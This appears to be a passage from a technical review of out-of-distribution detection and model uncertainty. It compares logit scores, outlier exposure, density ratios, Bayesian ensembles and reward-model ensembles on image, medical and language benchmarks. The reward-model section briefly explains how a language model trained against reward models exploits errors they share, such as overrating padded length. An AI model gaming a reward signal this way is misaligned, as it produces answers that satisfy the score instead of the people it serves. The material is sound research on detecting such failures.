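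The scores based on logits also missed most of the OOD images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the familiar data. Scoring by the highest class probability gave an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, so about two-thirds of the OOD images passed as familiar. Three other scores, including entropy, averaged more than 60%. Larger networks with more varied training data did better. On ImageNet-OOD, scoring by the largest logit gave an FPR@95 of 80% for a ResNet-50 and 45% for the largest network.

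These scores come from single networks and measure total uncertainty about the label, so the results don't directly test function variance, but they show that confident answers on unfamiliar images are common. Familiar images caused errors too. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with only the ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes, the AUROC was about 0.6.

Benchmark errors can exaggerate the problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examined a different set of tests and found that the supposedly OOD images in one of them included a class from the training data. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper treats this as a separate fault from the one Li and colleagues describe, because it disappears when the test is corrected.

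A more accurate classifier is not always better at detecting unfamiliar inputs either. Li and colleagues found that detection generally improved with accuracy across 54 networks, but varied more among networks with accuracies of about 75% or higher. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) trained the same architecture, ResNet-50, in 56 ways and found that detection, averaged over 21 methods, first improved and then got worse as accuracy rose.

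### Training a classifier to be unsure

One remedy is to train the classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Outlier exposure adds a second set of images to the training data and minimises

loss on familiar images + α·(loss on outliers)

The loss on outliers is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability. Uncertainty about the label therefore signals unfamiliarity by design, at least for inputs that resemble the outliers.

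Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without this extra term, using α = 0.5. They used TIN-597, a collection of images from other classes, as outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the datasets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the outliers.

It also made the classifier less accurate on familiar images and on images with covariate shift, which still belong to the known classes. On the shifted images, which included noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images and pictures of similar objects from other collections, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training. A blurred truck and a photograph from an unknown class may both look unlike the training images, so training the classifier to be unsure about the photograph can also make it unsure about the truck.

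Another remedy is to add an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly assigned bottles and cans to that class, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. The examples have to represent the unfamiliar inputs that will occur later, which is difficult if those inputs all differ from one another.

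### Why density does not settle the matter

If label uncertainty answers the wrong question, it seems natural to estimate the density of the training inputs, p(x), directly. D'Angelo and Henning's interpretation of function variance as a constant minus p(x) has the same aim. But a low density does not by itself make an input likely to be OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability increases with the ratio

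p(x | OOD) / p(x)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score detects more out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs for a given share of false alarms than the ratio of the density of OOD inputs to the density of familiar inputs. The training data give no information about the numerator of this ratio.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with familiar inputs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD inputs from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density of the familiar inputs is lowest far from zero in either direction, so a detector that uses it flags both large negative and large positive values, and has an AUROC of 0.855. A detector that uses the ratio of the two densities flags only large positive values and has an AUROC of 0.921. The best model for detection here is therefore a very poor model of the training inputs, and it detects OOD inputs better than a perfect model does.

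They found something similar with ImageNet features from a ResNet-50. A mixture of Gaussians fitted the familiar features best when they estimated its covariance matrix from the training images. As they moved this matrix towards the identity, the fit got worse but the detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

Density also depends on how one records the input. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, so no value looks unusual. If one records y = x² instead, the density is 5 at y = 0.01 (x = 0.1) and 0.56 at y = 0.81 (x = 0.9), a ninefold difference between inputs that had equal density before. The ratio stays the same, because the change multiplies its numerator and denominator by the same factor.

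A density can also represent more detail than the user cares about. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with a thousand breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half the images are of dogs, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed, so any dog is far less typical than any cat under a model that has learned the frequency of every breed. Someone who wants to detect other animals would need to model a coarser description, such as "dog or cat". Choosing that description means deciding which differences count as unfamiliar.

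Using p(x) alone amounts to assuming that p(x | OOD) is the same everywhere in the chosen coordinates. This may be a reasonable default when nothing is known about the unfamiliar inputs. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) replies to Li and colleagues that its uncertainty score, unlike ensembles, compares each test input with the training data. The paper does not claim to resolve the problem.

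### Deciding when to defer

The case for using model uncertainty is stronger when the goal is to avoid mistakes than when it is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A system that passes difficult cases to a person needs an estimate of how reliable its answer is. It does not need to flag a harmless change, such as a new scanner whose images it still diagnoses correctly.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise using regret, the difference between a model's expected loss at an input and the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve there. If the best prediction is 1.0 and the model predicts 0.7, the regret under squared error is 0.09. The best prediction is unknown, but a Bayesian model can average the regret over its posterior. This average equals the function variance under squared error, and the mutual information for classification with log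 loss.

Epistemic uncertainty therefore estimates avoidable error, whereas the best score for OOD detection is the density ratio. Paplhám and colleagues compare the two in a one-dimensional regression problem where they know the true function, the noise and the input density. In one region the function oscillates rapidly, another has few training inputs, and a third is noisy. The density ratio flags the region with few inputs, regret (the avoidable error) flags the inputs where the prediction is wrong, and total expected loss flags the noisy region.

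A system that defers can combine the two parts of the loss. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best rule under limits on both total loss and regret defers when

(1 − λ)·(unavoidable loss) + λ·(regret)

exceeds a threshold, for some λ between 1/2 and 1. With λ = 1/2, the rule ranks inputs by total expected loss. With λ = 1, it ignores the noise, which makes sense if the person who takes over faces the same noise and could do no better.

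To compare the goals on real data, they tested 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and used the spread of these labels as the true label probabilities. They ranked the methods by how well each identified regret and by how well each detected OOD images. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.18 for near OOD images and 0.04 for far ones. The regret rankings from two training runs had a correlation of 0.93, so chance differences between runs do not explain the disagreement.

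The disagreement was smaller in other settings, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.47 on a dataset of faces labelled with apparent ages, and between 0.22 and 0.53 on CIFAR-10H with other loss functions. The study shows that a method can be good at one task and poor at the other, but it measured regret only on familiar images, so it doesn't show how high regret is on unfamiliar inputs. Regret within the known classes isn't a useful measure for an image from an unknown class, because every available label is wrong.

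According to *probly*, researchers who evaluate uncertainty methods use out-of-distribution (OOD) detection mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that the best uncertainty measure depends on the task. Mutual information was the most reliable for OOD detection, while a measure matched to the task's loss was best for deciding when to abstain.

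In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) compared detecting OOD inputs with detecting wrong diagnoses. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and on breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as OOD inputs. The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-18. In the wrong-diagnosis columns, the AUROC measures how well a score separates wrong diagnoses from correct ones.

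| Score | Rulers: OOD | Rulers: wrong diagnoses | Annotations: OOD | Annotations: wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.663 |
| Mutual information, Monte Carlo dropout | 0.495 | 0.640 | 0.558 | 0.667 |
| Highest class probability, deep ensemble | 0.499 | 0.642 | 0.560 | 0.664 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.769 | 0.621 | 0.771 | 0.527 |

The uncertainty scores were close to chance at detecting the rulers and annotations but moderately useful for finding wrong diagnoses. The Mahalanobis distance was much better at OOD detection. For finding wrong diagnoses, it was almost useless on the ultrasound images but only slightly worse than the uncertainty scores on the skin photographs. Dropout's mutual information gave the same results as the entropy of a single network, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a more accurate posterior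 could do.

To test whether rulers and annotations affect diagnoses despite carrying no diagnostic information, Anthony and Kamnitsas covered them with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and ran the networks again. Some diagnoses changed, including some that had been correct only because of the ruler or annotation and were therefore unreliable. These additions could also make the network more confident, so a low uncertainty score could not show that the novelty was harmless.

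*MOOD* gives some evidence that unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect when they cause larger prediction errors. In its materials tasks, detectors had higher AUROCs where errors on OOD materials were larger relative to those on familiar ones. If this held elsewhere, detectors would tend to miss the less harmful cases, but the dogs that a network confidently classified as trucks are a clear exception.

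Anthony and Kamnitsas recommend using both kinds of score. They first removed images with a large Mahalanobis distance, then those with a low class probability. The system diagnosed the remaining images more accurately, and fewer of them contained rulers or annotations, but it also rejected more images than with either score alone.

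## How well model uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs in experiments

Experiments usually treat one dataset as familiar and another as OOD, and the choice of OOD dataset can matter more than the choice of method. For example, the infinitely wide ReLU network was much better at distinguishing pairs of digits from pictures of clothing than from the remaining digits.

Benchmarks therefore tend to report near and far OOD separately, but these labels are a poor guide to difficulty. *probly* uses ImageNet as the familiar data. Its near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of objects from outside ImageNet's thousand classes, and its far sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals) and Textures. The mutual information of a deep ensemble had AUROCs of 0.717 on SSB-hard, 0.849 on NINCO, 0.815 on iNaturalist and 0.825 on Textures. NINCO, a near set, was the easiest of the four to detect. The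 AUROCs for the two near sets differed by 0.13, which their average of 0.783 does not show.

None of the image benchmarks in this section tests uncertainty in a gap between groups of training images. A high AUROC on them shows that uncertainty tends to be higher on images from elsewhere, but it could still be low in such a gap. The UCI datasets with the middle third held out test something similar for regression. An equivalent for images would be to train a network on photographs of cars taken from the front and from the side, then test it on photographs taken at 45 degrees.

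### Bayesian methods against a single network

*probly* compares 23 methods with a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet and runs a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. It scores each input by the method's epistemic uncertainty, which is the mutual information for methods that average several predictions. For CIFAR-10, the near OOD set is CIFAR-100, and the far sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and photographs of places. The table gives AUROCs for some of the methods, averaged over three training runs.

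| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
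| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

On far OOD images, the deep ensemble raised the ImageNet AUROC from 0.779 to 0.820, so the chance of rating a random unfamiliar image as more familiar than a random familiar one fell from 22% to 18%. On near OOD images, the AUROC rose by only 0.006.

Only seven of the 23 methods beat the single network on both the near and far ImageNet sets. One of them is temperature scaling, which divides a single network's logits by a constant and involves no model uncertainty. It did slightly better than the deep ensemble on the near sets. A simple correction to one network's confidence may therefore provide part of the apparent benefit of Bayesian methods.

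The credal wrapper had the highest AUROC in every column of the table. It also starts from an ensemble, but it treats the members' predictions as the limits of a set of plausible probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of averaging them. It then scores the input by how much the distributions in the set differ. It beat the deep ensemble by between 0.008 and 0.024, probably because of this different score, since both methods use the same kind of networks.

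The score can matter even more. *probly* repeated the comparison with a measure that counts only disagreement about which label is most probable, so it is zero whenever every member picks the same label. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar, this lowered the AUROC of the same deep ensembles from 0.901 to 0.799 and that of SNGP from 0.847 to 0.563. The members usually pick the same label for unfamiliar images too, so the useful differences are in the probabilities they give that label.

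Sub-ensembles save computation by sharing most of a network's layers among their members, which leaves the members little room to differ. On CIFAR-10, their mutual information detected OOD images no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.502 on near OOD images and 0.498 on far ones. Their total uncertainty still identified wrong answers on familiar images as well as a single network's did.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues found that SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs better than an ensemble of ten networks in all four of their tests, but in the 2026 comparison it did worse than a single network in every column. The older image tests used a Dempster–Shafer score instead of mutual information, which may account for part of the difference. The SNGP classifier in *probly* also seems to have been weaker. When the models could abstain on the ImageNet images they were most uncertain about, SNGP's accuracy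 averaged 89.2% over all abstention rates, compared with 92.7% for the single network.

The advantage of deep ensembles, first reported in 2016, has held up better. They beat the single network in every column, and *probly* recommends them to people who need one method for several tasks. But on ImageNet their advantage is modest, and they need several times as much training as a single network.

### Small training sets

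Bayesian methods should help most when data are scarce, because many functions then fit the data and a single network represents only one of them. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this by training LeNet-5, a small image network, on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits. They trained it both in the ordinary way and as a BNN with a mean-field posterior, from which they drew 500 sets of weights.

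Their unfamiliar images were clothing, letters in various fonts, handwritten characters from fifty alphabets, and Japanese characters. The table averages the AUROCs over these four sets. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the BNN's averaged prediction. The distance scores measure how far an input's logits are from those of nearby training images, adjusted for how clearly the input belongs to one class.

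| Training digits | Ordinary network, entropy | Ordinary network, distance | BNN, mutual information | BNN, predictive entropy | BNN, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.468 | 0.849 | 0.867 | 0.858 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 0.733 | 0.870 | 0.904 | 0.918 | 0.938 |
| 5,000 | 0.794 | 0.940 | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.964 |

The BNN's advantage in detecting unfamiliar inputs by entropy is very large with 500 digits and still substantial with 5,000. With 500 digits, the ordinary network's entropy detected unfamiliar inputs worse than chance on average. Its AUROC was 0.145 on the characters from fifty alphabets, so the network was usually more confident about an unfamiliar character than about a digit.

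Much of the difference disappears when the ordinary network also uses a distance score. With 500 digits, its AUROC rises from 0.468 to 0.849, close to the 0.867 that the BNN reaches with mutual information. The ordinary network's logits already contained the information needed to recognise most of the unfamiliar images, but computing the entropy discarded it. Computing the same distance score from the BNN's average logits raises the AUROC by another 0.02 to 0.07.

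The ordinary network was also a weak baseline. With 500 digits, it classified 84.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.6% for the BNN. Raina and Schmah describe its training as approximate maximum likelihood, so it had no prior, whereas they tuned the BNN's prior. Izmailov and colleagues compared an HMC-sampled BNN with a network that had a penalty on large weights, and the BNN was less accurate on very small training sets. The two studies also used different approximations, so their results don't contradict each other. A fairer test of the benefit of averaging would give both networks the same prior.

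The results on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images are less favourable to model disagreement. Here Raina and Schmah started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and centred the BNN's prior on the pretrained weights.

| Unfamiliar images | Fine-tuned network, entropy | BNN, predictive entropy | BNN, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.827 | 0.834 | 0.784 |
| Places | 0.925 | 0.934 | 0.608 |
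| Textures | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.564 |

The Bayesian neural network's predictive entropy beat the single network by at most 0.011, but its mutual information did much worse than either. Only the mutual information isolates the uncertainty that is supposed to reveal unfamiliar inputs. Averaging over the posterior helped here because it improved the total entropy of the prediction.

Mutual information detected textures poorly, with an AUROC of only 0.564, and the errors were concentrated in just over half of the familiar images. A threshold low enough to flag 95% of the textures also flagged 55% of the familiar images. The other 45% had lower mutual information than nearly all the textures, as a detector needs. Given the AUROC, the flagged familiar images must have had higher mutual information than about three-quarters of the textures, on average. The posterior samples therefore disagreed more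 about many ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs than about most of the textures, which contain no object.

Starting from a pretrained network may be part of the reason. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, replaced between 10% and 50% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. This should raise the expected entropy, but a good measure of function uncertainty should change little. They divided the percentage change in mutual information by the percentage change in expected entropy. This ratio was never above 0.04 when they trained the whole network as a BNN. With Bayesian layers on top of a frozen pretrained network, it was between 0.74 and 1.83, so the mutual information responded strongly to label noise.

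Raina and Schmah trained all the layers of their network, so this explanation is only a possibility. If correct, it would matter for current practice because most people now start from a pretrained network.

### Why larger models can disagree less

Kirsch describes how mutual information can vanish even though the individual models still disagree. Suppose at some unfamiliar input, half of all trained networks give label A a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%. The averaged prediction is 50/50, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

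If each member of the ensemble is itself the average of a group of networks, the networks' differences partly cancel within each group. With groups of four, two groups are likely to give similar predictions, and the mutual information between the label and the choice of group is only 0.13 bits. With groups of twelve it is 0.04 bits, and it tends to zero as the groups grow, because every group's average approaches 50/50. The total entropy is 1 bit throughout. The networks within each group still disagree, but comparing the groups' averages can't detect this.

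In a regression example, Kirsch trained ten groups of networks on four noisy observations of a sine wave. As the groups grew from one network to 64, the spread between the groups' predictions shrank everywhere, including in the gaps between the observations. With 64 networks per group, we expect the variance at every input to be about 1/64 of its value with one. Ensembles of random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way.

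Kirsch also divided 24 Wide-ResNet-28-1 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups of one, two, three, four, six, eight and twelve. As the groups grew, the mutual information on SVHN's images of house numbers concentrated near zero, and the AUROC for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10 slowly fell. Kirsch attributes this fall directly to the loss of uncertainty.

Another possible cause is the small number of groups, since dividing 24 networks into groups of twelve leaves only two to compare. If the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, a variance estimated from two values has a standard error of about 141% of the true variance, compared with 29% for 24 values. Such a noisy estimate of the disagreement would change the ranking of inputs, while smaller disagreement would not necessarily do so. Enlarging the groups while keeping their number fixed would separate the two effects.

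Kirsch suggests that something similar happens inside a single large network, because each unit in a wide layer adds up the outputs of many others, much as an ensemble averages its members. If this hypothesis, which Kirsch calls implicit ensembling, is right, an ensemble of very wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles.

Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, starting with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and then multiplying these widths by up to 128. The unfamiliar inputs were images of clothing from FashionMNIST.

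| Width | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | AUROC, mutual information | AUROC, total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

The widest networks disagreed about clothing images half as much as the narrowest, with about the same accuracy on digits. The AUROC still rose slightly because the mutual information fell even more on digits. The mutual information was on average about six times higher for clothing than for digits in the narrowest networks and about eleven times higher in the widest.

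Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) had already reported a decline of this kind in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. Contrary to expectation, they found that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models, and sometimes also when there was little training data. According to Kirsch, their networks became significantly worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when trained on CIFAR-10 images, but not when trained on MNIST digits. In larger networks, the ranking of inputs by uncertainty can therefore deteriorate along with the size of the uncertainty, but it doesn't always.

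Kirsch presents implicit ensembling as one possible explanation and supports it by extracting ten smaller networks from a single wide one. Each keeps a different subset of the original weights, chosen so that it still classifies the training digits well. Together they recovered most of the mutual information of an ordinary ensemble, which measures how much its members disagree. But their total entropy was worse at detecting clothing than the wide network's entropy.

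The members of an ensemble of linear models can disagree away from the data, as they did in Young's linear ensembles, which had no penalty on the weights. Kirsch also argues that the members of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks would all learn the same function when training becomes equivalent to fitting a linear model with fixed features, as it can in theory. Young's result shows that this is not true in general.

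### The size of the uncertainty and its ranking of inputs

If a larger network halves the mutual information of every input, its AUROC stays the same and only the threshold has to change, as with the straight-line model after more training data.

A large average difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs does not guarantee a good ranking either. Toure and Stephens trained a BNN to predict deaths among intensive-care patients, then used newborns as the unfamiliar inputs. They calculated several scores from the same posterior:

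| Score | Average for newborns divided by average for familiar patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the highest class probability | 1.24 | 0.688 |
| Mutual information | 1.61 | 0.802 |
| Sum of the variances of the class probabilities | 1.71 | 0.778 |
| Sum of those variances, each divided by twice its class's average probability | 1.62 | 0.815 |

The plain sum of variances had the highest ratio but a lower AUROC than mutual information. A few patients with very high scores can raise an average without changing which patient scores higher in most pairs. Toure and Stephens found that in both groups, most values of the summed variance were close to zero, with a long tail of high values.

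Toure and Stephens propose the last score in the table, an approximation to mutual information. It divides the variance of each class's probability by the average probability, which gives more weight to disagreement about improbable classes. If the models' probabilities for a class average 1%, their variance can't exceed about 0.01, however much the models disagree, so that class adds almost nothing to a plain sum of variances.

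Mutual information clearly beat the highest class probability in this experiment and in a similar one with clothing as the familiar images and Japanese characters as the unfamiliar ones. The training sets had 40,000 and 50,000 examples, so measuring disagreement can help even when the dataset isn't small. However, the networks were small, and Toure and Stephens trained every layer as part of the BNN. They caution that their results don't show mutual information or their own score to be reliable detectors in general.

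### Language models and reward models

It is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to a large language model. Its developers may have trained it on trillions of words and usually don't disclose which ones, so outsiders can't check whether the training data included a question or a close paraphrase of it. Almost every long prompt is a new sequence of words, but most prompts combine familiar words and topics. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by fine-tuning the model on a smaller dataset and defining familiarity relative to that dataset. But an input absent from the smaller dataset may still have been common in the original training data.

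Bayesian inference also becomes computationally practical during fine-tuning, because a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,000 parameters instead of 17 million. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, applied a Laplace approximation to these parameters and found that it made the fine-tuned models much better calibrated. On questions from other datasets, they measured accuracy and calibration, but not how well the uncertainty identified the unfamiliar questions.

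A posterior over the adapter leaves out all uncertainty about the original weights. If the original model is wrong about a topic that the fine-tuning data don't cover, every sample from the posterior is likely to repeat the error, so the samples will disagree little.

Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, measured disagreement between language models directly, although not for detecting unfamiliar inputs. They gave the models passages with questions about them, and in half the cases removed the key information from the passage. They grouped answers with the same meaning, calculated entropies over the groups, and tested how well each score identified the damaged passages and, on undamaged passages, the wrong answers. Two ensembles consisted of fine-tuned versions of one Gemma model, and a third combined models from four developers.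 The table gives AUROCs.

| Ensemble | Damaged passages: disagreement | Damaged passages: total entropy | Wrong answers: disagreement | Wrong answers: total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of Gemma E2B | 0.600 | 0.734 | 0.663 | 0.769 |
| Versions of Gemma E4B | 0.608 | 0.761 | 0.533 | 0.781 |
| Four different models | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.721 | 0.752 |

Disagreement was worse than total entropy in every case. It worked best for the four different models, as we would expect if versions of one model share most of their errors. But this pattern did not hold on a second dataset, of questions without passages, where disagreement between the four models had an AUROC of only 0.578 for detecting wrong answers, lower than for either set of Gemma versions.

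For damaged passages, a third score was the most reliable. Vashurin and colleagues generated several ways to fill in the missing information and measured how much the answers changed between them, which gave AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.79. Damage removes information from the input, and there is no particular reason to expect models to disagree if they all detect that the answer is missing.

Shared errors are more serious in reward models. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new answers, and developers train a language model to produce answers with high scores. This training moves the language model's answers away from those that people compared and towards any kind that the reward model overrates. One proposed safeguard is to use several reward models and lower the scores of answers on which they disagree.

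Suppose five reward models give a good answer an average score of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. They give a long, padded answer an average of 8.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, because people in the training data usually preferred longer answers and all five models learned to reward length. Subtracting a penalty of twice the standard deviation lowers the scores to 5.0 and 7.6, so the padded answer's lead grows from 2.0 to 2.6.

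In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with similar performance on familiar data could give very different scores to the answers a language model produced after training. An ensemble therefore gave some protection against errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained with different random seeds generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. But neither kind stopped the language model from exploiting errors that all the members shared.

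A penalty depends on the size of the uncertainty as well as its ranking. A penalty of twice the standard deviation becomes weaker if the predictions of larger reward models differ less, even if they still differ most on the answers that should be penalized. A detector can solve this problem by recomputing its threshold, but a penalty needs a new multiplier, which can't be chosen from familiar data alone.

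### How rare unfamiliar inputs are

A detector's usefulness also depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose 1% of a system's 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and its detector has an FPR@95 of 60%, slightly better than the averages that Li and colleagues measured for common scores on ImageNet. The detector misses 60 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs and flags the other 40. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar inputs, producing 495 false alarms.

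Only 40 of the detector's 535 alarms, or 7%, are correct. Even with a perfect ranking, only 17% would be correct at this threshold, because the detector would flag all 100 unfamiliar inputs but still raise the 495 false alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the original detector would then miss more than the 60 unfamiliar inputs it misses now.

Benchmarks usually contain far more unfamiliar inputs than this. Toure and Stephens used 10,000 images of Japanese characters as the unfamiliar inputs. If half of the 10,000 inputs in the earlier example were unfamiliar, the same detector would flag 2,000 unfamiliar inputs and 250 familiar ones, so 89% of its alarms would be correct.
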